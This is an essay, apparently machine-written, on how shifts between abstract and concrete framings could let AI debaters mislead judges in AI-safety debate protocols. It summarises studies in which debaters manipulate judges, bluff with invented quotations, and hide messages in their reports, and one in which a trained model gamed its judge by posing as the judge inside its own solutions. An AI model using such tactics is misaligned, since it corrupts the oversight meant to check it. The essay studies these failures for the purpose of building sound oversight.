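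Skill at naming fallacies also doesn't measure resistance to them. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* that GPT-4 scored only about 0.50 on a set of examples with 13 kinds of fallacy. But a judge might reject a bad argument without being able to name its fallacy, or name the fallacy correctly in a quiz and still be persuaded by it in a debate.

LoFa follows a model through several rounds, but none of the three resources labels changes in the level of description from one turn to the next. To label them, annotators would have to read a whole debate and mark whether each statement is about Dana's act, another case, a kind of act or a rule. They would then compare each statement with the speaker's previous one about the same thing. If they also recorded how much each statement claimed, a motte-and-bailey argument would appear as a move from a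 bold claim to a more modest one and back.

### An experiment with Dana's case

An experiment can isolate the effect of a shift by giving judges the same facts and changing only what a speaker adds. The following design is illustrative, and its results are invented. Every judge reads that Dana leaked a memo showing falsified brake tests, although she had promised secrecy. The account also says that a brake failure had injured a child before the leak, that the leak led to a recall, and whether Dana could have gone to a regulator. The judge then decides whether she did the right thing.

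| Version | What the speaker adds |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Dana gave a journalist a confidential memo." |
| Paraphrase control | "Dana passed a confidential memo to a journalist." |
| Upward shift against Dana | "Dana betrayed her employer's trust." |
| Upward shift for Dana | "Dana protected the public." |
| Downward shift against Dana | "Then you must also approve of the clerk who leaked patients' records." |
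| Downward shift for Dana | "Think of the child hurt when the brakes failed." |

The line about the clerk makes sense only if somebody has already defended leaks made for reasons of conscience, so every version should include that defence. The researchers would also need extra versions to separate the effects of the level of description from those of loaded words and vividness. "Dana disclosed confidential information" would be a less condemning version of the line about betrayal, and "an earlier brake failure injured a child" mentions the same harm as the defender's plea without the request to picture it.

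These versions test the effect of a description, but a shift is a change of description during an argument. To test the change itself, one speaker could talk about the memo in the first turn and betrayal in the second, while another talks about betrayal in both. If both speakers have the same effect on judges, the general description matters but switching to it partway through doesn't.

For the swap test, the researchers would write a matched case for each original, such as the one about the campaign group's employee. A model should judge the two cases in separate conversations, so that it can't repeat its first answer. The researchers would then count how often the verdicts differ, both with neutral wording and with the speaker's framing. If the verdicts differ more often when the case is described with the word "betrayed", the word is leading the model to treat similar people differently.

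One case isn't enough, because a judge might have unusual views about car companies. Suppose the researchers write 800 cases of this kind and get a verdict on the neutral version of each. They randomly choose 400 to present again with a framing that favours the other verdict, and present the remaining 400 again as paraphrases. The verdict flips in 120 of the framed cases, or 30 percent, and in 72 of the paraphrased ones, or 18 percent. The estimated effect of the framing is the difference, 12 percentage points.

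The uncertainty depends on both flip rates. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 6 to 18 points. The framing very probably has some effect in cases like these, but the experiment can't show whether it is modest or fairly large.

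This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Researchers often save work by writing a few stories and producing many variations of each, but a judge tends to react similarly to variations of the same story. If each group of 400 consisted of 40 stories with ten variations each, and the correlation between flips within a story were 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The interval would then run from about 2 to 22 points. Asking about Dana 400 times would be even less informative, because it would measure only how consistently the judge answers questions about Dana.

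In this design, as in FRAGILE, the framing always opposes the judge's first verdict. If the researchers instead used "betrayed" for every case, they could flip only the verdicts that had first favoured the employee. A judge who condemned nearly everyone at first would then have a low flip rate and might look hard to sway. With a fixed framing, it is better to report the change in the share of condemning verdicts.

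### Effect, frequency and unfairness

The experiment measures how a shift affects a judge, but not how often models use it. To measure frequency, researchers need arguments that models wrote without instructions to shift, and annotators who mark each change between abstract and concrete framing. The overall effect depends on both measures. If a shift changes 12 verdicts per 100 arguments that contain it, and 5 percent of a model's arguments contain it, it changes about 6 verdicts per 1,000 arguments. If half of the arguments contain it, it changes about 60. These estimates assume that the shifts a model produces without instructions are as persuasive as the ones the researchers wrote.

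Neither figure measures whether the shifts are unfair. In one example, the defender draws a principle from the case of the nurse the critic once praised, then applies it to Dana. The move from the nurse to the principle is an upward shift that may well change a judge's mind, and it should. But a clumsy accusation of betrayal might be unfair yet persuade nobody. If researchers counted every shift as a fault, a model could get a perfect score by never stating a principle or offering a counterexample.

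Averaging fair and unfair shifts together can also hide which kind is persuasive. A 12-point average could come from equal numbers of fair shifts with a 20-point effect and unfair shifts with a 4-point effect, and the judge would then be responding mostly to good arguments. The average would be the same if the two effects were swapped, but that would be a serious problem. Researchers therefore have to label shifts as fair or unfair before estimating the effect of each kind, and the labellers shouldn't know which shifts changed a verdict.

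Annotators asked "Is this unfair?" might reward the side they like. It is better to give them the agreed facts and ask narrower questions, such as whether Dana's case has the feature that makes betrayal bad, or whether the speaker described both sides' concerns at the same level of generality. Half of the annotators could see each shift in the matched case, where it helps the other side. If annotators call "betrayed" unfair when it hurts Dana but fair when it hurts the campaign group's employee, their labels reflect their sympathies.

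Even careful annotators will still disagree on some cases, because people who agree about every fact may differ about what makes betrayal wrong. Researchers should publish each annotator's labels along with any majority verdict, so that readers can distinguish a shift that divides careful people from one that nearly everyone finds misleading.

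## Can a debater use such shifts to mislead the judge in AI debate?

In an AI debate about Dana, the critic and the defender would both be AI systems rewarded in training for winning. Each would have a reason to describe her act at whatever level of generality is most likely to persuade the judge, and to expose the other for doing the same. Whether the shifts work depends on whether it is easier to sway the judge with one or to show the judge what is wrong with it.

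### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of its case, while its opponent only has to find one flaw. If the premise holds, an honest debater should usually beat a dishonest one of equal skill, and models trained on the judge's verdicts should learn to be honest.

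The judge only has to settle the narrow point that the debaters end up disputing, without understanding the whole case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a computer program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent attacks a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the live system runs.

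Buhl and colleagues use a comparison with the board game Go, taken from the 2018 proposal, to explain why a judge can learn about the whole case from one such exchange. The possible arguments and replies form a huge branching tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Strong players choose each move by looking ahead, so a single game is evidence of who had the better position. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that, with the help of perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge of very limited power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

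Debate of this kind relies on downward shifts. The opponent in the software example moves from "this change works" to one version number, which is fair because the author's case depends on that number. Both sides agree on how the version number affects whether the change works. Two systems debating Dana's case could be just as specific, citing the wording of her secrecy agreement or the date of the crash, and still disagree about what the detail implies. The premise also helps less when both descriptions of her act are true, because neither side has a lie to refute.

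### An invented debate about Dana

Suppose two copies of a model get three turns each to debate whether Dana did the right thing, before a judge who knows the agreed facts. The critic opens with the particular act, saying that Dana signed a secrecy agreement and then gave a confidential memo to a journalist. The defender accepts this but replies that the memo exposed falsified brake tests and led to a recall.

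In its second turn, the critic shifts to a more abstract framing. "So my opponent accepts that Dana betrayed her employer's trust," it says, and adds that no organization can survive if people betray it whenever they think best. The defender spends its second turn describing the danger to drivers, and objects only briefly to the word "betrayed". The critic then returns to the concrete framing, saying it only meant that Dana broke her agreement, which nobody denies. It also asks whether a person who betrays others deserves praise.

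To expose this, the defender needs to say something like: "My opponent said in its first turn that Dana broke a secrecy agreement, which I accept. In its second turn, it called this betrayal and spoke of people who betray an organization whenever they think best. Nothing in the first turn supports that. Betrayal is usually worse than a broken promise because the betrayer exploits someone's trust for gain, and Dana gained nothing. The question is whether the hidden danger justified breaking her promise."

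That takes 73 words, while the critic's sentence about betrayal took ten. If turns are limited to 100 words, the defender has 27 left for the brake tests and the recall. The judge also has to compare two of the critic's turns and follow a claim about why betrayal is bad. A judge who thinks betrayal is bad simply because it breaks a promise can reasonably reject that claim, and the defender will then have used most of its last turn on an argument that failed.

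The defender could have played the same trick with "protected the public", so training would reward whichever debater was more willing to use it.

In debate, the defender also has a written record to quote from and is rewarded in training for noticing when the critic's claim has changed. It had neither advantage in front of an impatient audience. A trained debater might become much better than most people at explaining such a change in a sentence or two. The premise of debate would then hold in Dana's case, even though nobody in it is lying.

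### Obfuscated arguments are a different problem

One known way for a dishonest debater to escape refutation is to present an argument with many steps, at least one of which is wrong, so that nobody can find the error in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. In their example, a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. To support this, the debater divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to find out which, it would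 have to find a factor, and no known method can do that quickly enough. If it challenges a range at random, it will probably pick one where the claim is true.

In the "prover-estimator" debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, only to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's figure for it will be off by only 10 points. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation gains the prover very little.

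The defender in Dana's debate has almost the opposite problem. It can locate the flaw exactly, in the word "betrayed", and an attentive judge may sense it too, but explaining it takes a lot of effort. Stating probabilities wouldn't help. Suppose the prover supports "Dana did wrong" with two smaller claims, that she betrayed a trust and that betraying a trust is wrong. If the rules accept these as enough to establish the conclusion, the estimator can only dispute them separately. A human judge who sees either claim by itself may well say yes, and the estimator will lose points for having doubted it. The weakness is in how the claims combine, since the first is true of a broken promise but the second is most convincing when people think of worse cases.

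### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Buhl and colleagues mention this weakness as one way their safety argument could fail. They write that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of its case, so that an invalid argument looks valid. A judge who sees only the last small claim wouldn't notice. They say debate with cross-examination avoids this but prover-estimator debate does not, although they hope later methods can combine the advantages of both.

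In cross-examination, which also goes back to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 work, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point. The defender could ask a copy of the critic from the second turn whether "betrayed" meant anything more than breaking the secrecy agreement. The copy doesn't know what the critic will need to say later, so it can't tailor its answer to fit. If it says no, the remark about people who betray organizations whenever they think best is unsupported. If it says yes, it has to say what else Dana did.

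This looks like a good defence against a motte-and-bailey argument, where the critic moves between a bold claim and a modest one. It should be weaker against a critic who picks one damning description and sticks to it. The copy can answer, truthfully and consistently, that Dana's employer trusted her with a secret and she gave it away. The judge still has to decide how closely Dana's act resembles the cases that make "betrayed" a serious accusation.

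### What the theory assumes about the judge

Mathematical work on debate represents human judgment as an oracle, a device that takes a question and returns an answer, and ignores how the person arrived at that answer. In these models, the correct answer to a hard question is the one that a very long calculation would reach by consulting the oracle wherever it needs human judgment. A debate succeeds if it reaches the same answer with much less work. If the judge is consistently prejudiced against anything described as betrayal, the long calculation will include that prejudice, and a debate that reproduces it counts as a success in the theory.

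The newest protocol also depends on the oracle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a debater who says that two-thirds of the papers in some field support a claim, where a majority would be enough to establish it. The opponent randomly picks one of the papers that the debater says support the claim. If a majority doesn't support it, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Repeating the debate makes it very likely that the opponent will expose the lie. But each attempt ends with a person judging one small claim, and a judge who gets that claim wrong can clear a liar or condemn an honest debater.

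Li and colleagues write that all earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgment as such a black box. They prove that no protocol that does so can handle problems of this kind with substantially fewer consultations than theirs, and conclude that further progress will require dropping the assumption. Their argument concerns efficiency rather than bias, but a theory that included some account of how people judge could also describe which descriptions tend to mislead them, which the current mathematics cannot represent.

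Buhl and colleagues are more explicit about the gap. They expect judges' random errors to cancel out over many debates, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. They consider good human judgments one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. They also note that a debate on whether a research report contains untrue claims might miss poor choices of framing and claims that are true but subtly misleading. The statement "Dana betrayed her employer's trust," for example, would pass such a check.

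### When the verdict is right but the judge is still misled

A debater might also use framing to influence the judge's beliefs about something other than the question in dispute. Suppose the debate is about whether the company falsified its brake tests. The debater arguing that it did could win honestly while referring throughout to "the papers that a disloyal engineer took". The judge would reach the correct verdict but also think less of Dana, even though nobody had argued for that.

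In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study mathematically how a debater can pursue a hidden aim while trying to win. The hidden aim is to reveal something about a second question. Many arguments can win, so the debater can choose among them by how well they serve that aim. In the paper's example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and selects evidence that also points to neglected maintenance.

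Holland and colleagues model debate as a long calculation in which one debater reports the probability of each step and the other may challenge a report. The reporting debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. They prove that if these biases are small enough, the debater's chance of winning changes by only about one percentage point. Meanwhile, the information about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the bias in each report and *T* is the number of steps, until the message is essentially complete.

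These results apply to very long debates. In the simplest version of the model, the largest bias that the proof treats as safe for the debater is 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* doesn't reach 1 until almost six million steps. The proof guarantees very little leakage in a debate of six turns. Human language may leak far more, since one word like "disloyal" can reveal more than a tiny change in a probability. The model measures how much a transcript reveals, but it doesn't represent language or how framing affects a judge's beliefs.

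Holland and colleagues also propose a remedy within the model, which is to let the opponent complain that a run of reports all lean in the same direction, even if each is accurate enough by itself. An unbiased debater would still win at least 60 percent of the time when its claim is true, while one with a large enough persistent bias would win less than 1 percent. Someone could make a similar complaint in ordinary language by pointing out that a speaker has called Dana's act a betrayal, a theft and a breach of loyalty, but has never mentioned the recall. The judge would then have to decide whether the pattern is unfair or reflects the facts.

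### An experiment with manipulative debaters

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that rhetoric can sway the judge of an AI debate. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. One AI debater accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet. The other accuses an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow, who wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Each debater describes the facts that help its case, makes its accusation, and then answers the other side. The judges never see the original story.

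The researchers wrote a plain version of each debate. They then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal, using one of four manipulations:

| Manipulation | What the debater does |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treats one early fact as the standard against which to measure everything else |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven kinds of bad argument, such as a straw man or a false dilemma |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language |
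| Verbosity | Makes a longer case, with an extra reason |

They applied each manipulation to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing the innocent suspect, with two versions of each. With the four plain ones, this made 68 debates in total. They recruited 400 people online, each of whom judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly. After excluding two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast, they had 369 judges.

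On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 percent of the time if it used a manipulation, and about 41 percent if its opponent did. The manipulations helped both true and false accusations, so verdicts depended less on which side was right.

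No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 74 people judged each kind, so we can't tell from these figures which manipulations work. The verbosity estimate is the hardest to interpret because the longer version contained another reason with its own supporting facts, and a judge who preferred it may have been responding to the extra evidence.

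Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise had it rewritten. This screening doesn't invalidate the result for people, who judged the debates separately, but unscreened manipulations would probably have a smaller effect. The analysis also treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they all concern the same four stories, so the interval understates the uncertainty about other stories.

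The most important limit for debate is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's turns but kept the other side's turns from the plain debate. The opponent disputed the accusation, but it could not object to a straw man or ask what a technical term meant, because neither appeared in the debate its turns came from. The experiment therefore measures how far rhetoric moves a judge when it goes unanswered, while the case for debate depends on the opponent challenging it.

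A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let *u* be the number of points a debater gains from a manipulation that nobody exposes. Let *e* be the change when the opponent does expose it, and *r* the share of debates in which that happens. The debater's average gain is

(1 − *r*)*u* + *re*.

If an unexposed shift gains 8 points and an exposed one loses 4, the shift benefits the manipulator on average as long as opponents expose it in fewer than two-thirds of debates. *e* includes the effect of the words the opponent has to use to explain the shift. If using those words hurts the opponent more than the judge's disapproval hurts the manipulator, *e* is positive, and the shift benefits the manipulator whether or not it is exposed. Liu and colleagues estimated something like *u* for other kinds of rhetoric, but *r* and *e* can't be worked out from their experiment.

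After giving their verdicts, participants said whether one side had seemed biased. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But the question came after the verdict, so people who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

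Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

### How close did the manipulations come to shifts between abstract and concrete framings?

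A few of the seven fallacies resemble upward shifts. The debater's instructions illustrated "moral equivalence" with the claim that "filing evidence late is no different from destroying it", because both keep the truth from the jury. This puts a small wrong and a serious one in the same broad category, as "That is theft" does with Dana and a burglar. The example of "hasty generalization" was the claim that a defendant's single outburst of temper "tells you exactly who he is". This moves from one act to a lasting trait, like the move from "Dana phoned a journalist" to "Dana is disloyal". The straw man example applies an upward shift to the opponent's words, turning a doubt about one timestamp into the claim that no digital record can ever be trusted.

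But the 16 debates were spread across seven fallacies, so the effect of any one fallacy couldn't be estimated separately, and the estimate for all of them together wasn't significant. The judges were also deciding who committed a crime, and a general description matters to that question only if it makes someone seem guiltier. In a debate about whether Dana did right, the description bears much more directly on the dispute. That might make judges more open to a shift, or it might make them examine it more carefully.

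### Debates that helped people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three rounds of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

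Of 92 people, 38 chose the true statement before reading the debate and 53 afterwards, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people changed from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Another 80 people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

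The debates clearly corrected more people than they misled. But the final accuracy, 53 out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing, which would get half of the answers right. The improvement looks large partly because people started below 50 percent. The difference between the final scores for debate and for the single adviser is also small enough to be chance.

Results for models depended on the model. The table shows accuracy for judges that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

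| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues told the models beforehand to hold a true or false belief about the subject, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 points but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The title is therefore a little too sweeping. Most of these models could also already answer many of the questions, so debate had little room to help. The debates clearly hurt the small Gemma model's performance, which is a reason to avoid using a very weak model as the judge.

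This experiment is consistent with the one with detective stories, because debate can improve people's judgments on average and still give an advantage to the side with the more manipulative rhetoric. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone for a verdict without a debate, so they can't tell whether a manipulated debate is worse than no debate. Carro and colleagues had debaters argue for false statements, but didn't compare more and less manipulative ways of doing so.

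### A rule against exploiting ambiguity

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters a rule that is directly relevant to such shifts. Each debater had to follow a consistent line of reasoning that matched a general position. For example, a debater arguing that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The rule was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. Without it, models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and just word it differently.

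Without the rule, that debater could have conceded that Concorde flew and then retreated to the more modest claim that it never flew "reliably". The judge would have had to notice that the word now meant something else. The rule forbids this, so the gain in human accuracy comes from debates in which the instructions prohibited one kind of evasion. Models that merely follow instructions may obey such a rule, but a model trained to win would have a reason to break it whenever the judge didn't notice.

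### Do corrections carry over to related claims?

If a debate about one case changes what the judge thinks about a whole subject, a debater could use it to sway the judge on other questions too. A judge who hears one vivid debate about Dana might become more tolerant of leaks in general, or less. The same process could be useful, because a judge who learns that supersonic airliners existed should also answer other questions about them more accurately.

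Carro and colleagues tested whether showing people a debate about one specific claim helps them judge a different claim on the same subject. For example, one of the 89 participants might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first claim before the debate and 58.4 percent on the second claim afterwards.

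They conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, but the evidence is weak. The final score wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the two scores come from different questions, so some of the rise may be due to the second question being easier. They also note that this group finished within a point of the people who answered about the claim they had just read about. But the uncertainty around that difference runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, so it's still possible that most of the 16-point gain from debate didn't carry over.

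The experiment also had a fact that linked the general subject to the specific claims, since if supersonic airliners existed, several other things follow. Moral principles are seldom linked so closely to cases, and approving of Dana's disclosure doesn't commit a judge to any particular view of the next leak.

### What does "misled" mean when nobody agrees on the answer?

Nearly all experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often the judge is right. Even studies of controversial subjects usually do this. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debates about COVID-19 and climate change with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views. They chose claims that they could check against reliable sources, and found that debate helps people assess such claims.

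Carro and other colleagues did use subjective questions in a separate 2025 study. Because these questions had no right answers, they measured how persuasive the models were, and found that models persuaded better when they argued for positions they already held. This might be reassuring on a factual question, since a capable model's beliefs are often true, but on a question like Dana's it could mean that the model's own moral leanings influence the verdict. They also found that when debaters took turns, judges favoured the one who spoke second, the opposite of the pattern in the detective debates.

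Carro and colleagues (2026) say they avoided subjective questions because a debate might change people's opinions without improving their judgment, and measuring improvement would need other standards, such as fairness. This is a real obstacle, but a judge can be misled about Dana even if nobody knows whether she did right.

In the simplest case, the judge ends the debate with a false belief about an agreed fact, such as that Dana's disclosure could have prevented the crash. A short quiz would reveal this mistake. A judge can also know all the facts and still base a verdict on a reason they would reject if they saw it clearly, such as the idea that Dana must have acted like a typical traitor. Researchers could look for this by showing judges the critic's three turns side by side and asking whether they stand by their decision. The answers would be only rough evidence, because some judges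 would refuse to change their minds out of pride and others might be responding to the new presentation.

Liu and colleagues' design offers another way, because their estimate of 8.6 points doesn't depend on knowing who committed the crime. It compares how often a side wins when it uses a manipulation with how often it wins when its opponent does. Researchers could do the same with Dana's case by assigning the upward shift to the critic in some debates and to the defender in others. If each side does better when it uses the shift, something other than the merits is affecting the verdicts. Researchers would still need to check that the shift is unfair, since a good counterexample would also help whichever side used it.

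Neither the detective debates nor the science debates varied the level of description by itself, so they don't show how many verdicts such a shift would change. A direct test would also need a condition that both experiments lacked, in which the opponent reads the shift, knows it can object, and has enough words left to make its own case after objecting.

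## What could protect judges from misleading shifts?

The most direct protection is an opponent who benefits from exposing the shift. If Dana's critic keeps winning debates by calling her act a betrayal, training should push the defender towards replies that counter this tactic. Developers could also use several judges, alter the judging model, or change the rules of debate. The rule changes are still only proposals. Researchers have tried the other three remedies, but on mathematics, factual questions and loaded wording rather than on shifts in the level of description.

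### Training against an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested whether adding a critic stops a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In some runs, the model only wrote solutions for the judge to assess. In others, the same model also argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed the same, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

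Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert remarks into its solutions in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

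With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. In disputes like Dana's, they would see only the judge's approval of the arguments rising.

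The critics learned two main ways to win votes: pointing out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, and quibbling about the wording of the problem, for instance whether its numbers had to be real. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the critic's reward was its share of the votes. In Dana's case, a trained defender might learn to point out that nothing in the critic's first turn supports the word "betrayed", but it might also learn to object to every general word the critic uses.

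Instructions did little to prevent this. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws ended up quibbling just like those told to attack. An instruction not to mislead the judge with a change of level would therefore probably lose its effect during training.

A judge of mathematics can also often check what it reads by solving the problem itself, an advantage that a judge of Dana's case lacks. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge solve the problems, it got about two-thirds of them right. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critics responded by bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question, and they easily swayed the judge.

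Letting the solver answer the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy. With this extra turn, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with a single critique. But the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the improvement didn't come from a calm exchange of reasons. A judge can also check an invented quotation against the record, but a description like "Dana betrayed her employer's trust" would pass that check.

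In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues point out that even programming is partly fuzzy, since people want code that is easy to maintain as well as passes its tests. They also warn that on fuzzy tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Why word limits make shifts harder to expose

In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that training through debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. This worked, although critics with 150 words used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

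A limit of this kind barely hinders a critic who can name the line where a proof goes wrong, but it hinders one who has to explain why a description is misleading. In the invented debate about Dana, the defender needed 73 words to explain what was wrong with a ten-word sentence about betrayal. A 50-word limit would rule out that reply, and a 150-word limit would leave 77 words for the brake tests and the recall. The accusation fits within either limit. Shorter turns therefore favour the debater who applies a label, but removing the limit favours whoever writes more, whether or not they are right.

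A judge less biased by length would ease this dilemma, because developers could allow longer replies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much judges favoured answers with harmless padding. A small Qwen3 model had a bias score of 0.547, while the stronger MiniMax models scored about 0.13, so better judges reduce the bias but don't remove it.

Giving the defender more words also doesn't help if it can't turn its knowledge into a convincing reply. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it became accurate. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. A defender could likewise learn to recognize a misleading shift long before it learned to convince a judge of it.

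Training against an opponent is also slower. To keep it stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch of examples to teach the model to solve problems, with the other half teaching it to criticize.

### Using several judges

Suppose a misleading shift fools any one judge 20 percent of the time, and the judges make mistakes independently. A majority of three judges would then be wrong only 10.4 percent of the time. This is the appeal of a jury, but it depends on judges making different mistakes.

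In their debates about science and technology, Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate verdicts into small panels and gave more weight to the votes of confident members. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent afterwards. When all votes counted equally, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

Most of that rise comes from reading the debate. The people whose verdicts went into these panels were individually right about 61 percent of the time after the debate, so voting added only about one to four points. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent when groups talked the question over for a few minutes.

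Weighting by confidence helped because confident people were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 chose correctly 75 percent of the time. This weighting could backfire in Dana's case, because a word like "betrayed" may make listeners more confident in a verdict without giving them a better reason for it. Weighting their votes more heavily would then increase the effect of the shift.

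No method of combining verdicts from a panel of language models was significantly more accurate than the judges were before the debate. With equal votes, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5 to 53.8 percent accuracy, and using seven copies didn't significantly improve the result. But the design made a large gain unlikely. Carro and colleagues had told each model to start with a true or a false belief about the subject, and in half of the panels most members had the false one. The models mostly kept these beliefs, so the majority was wrong about half the time. This is weak evidence about ordinary panels, but it illustrates how voting preserves an error that most members share.

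Forcing the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those in the majority. They seem to have followed the majority more than the arguments.

Mixed panels did better in discussion. Seven judges drawn from several companies' models, each with a different invented background, scored 61.3 percent before reading the debate, 58.3 percent after reading it, and 64.3 percent after talking to one another. About half of the gain from discussion therefore only made up for the loss from reading the debate. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could explain the benefit.

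### Why shared errors defeat voting

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries on a simpler task. Small models judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct, and they could see a reference answer. The researchers tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury took three times the work of a single judge and was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 points more than the best single judge at 89.55 percent.

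Their explanation is that the best judges make mostly the same mistakes. Let *K* be the number of judges, *ε* the share of cases each one gets wrong, and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. The variance of the jury's average error is then

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

If the judges' errors are unrelated, *ρ* is zero and the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. If all the judges make the same errors, *ρ* is one, the bracket equals *K*, and adding judges doesn't reduce the variance. Dividing *K* by the bracket gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance as the jury.

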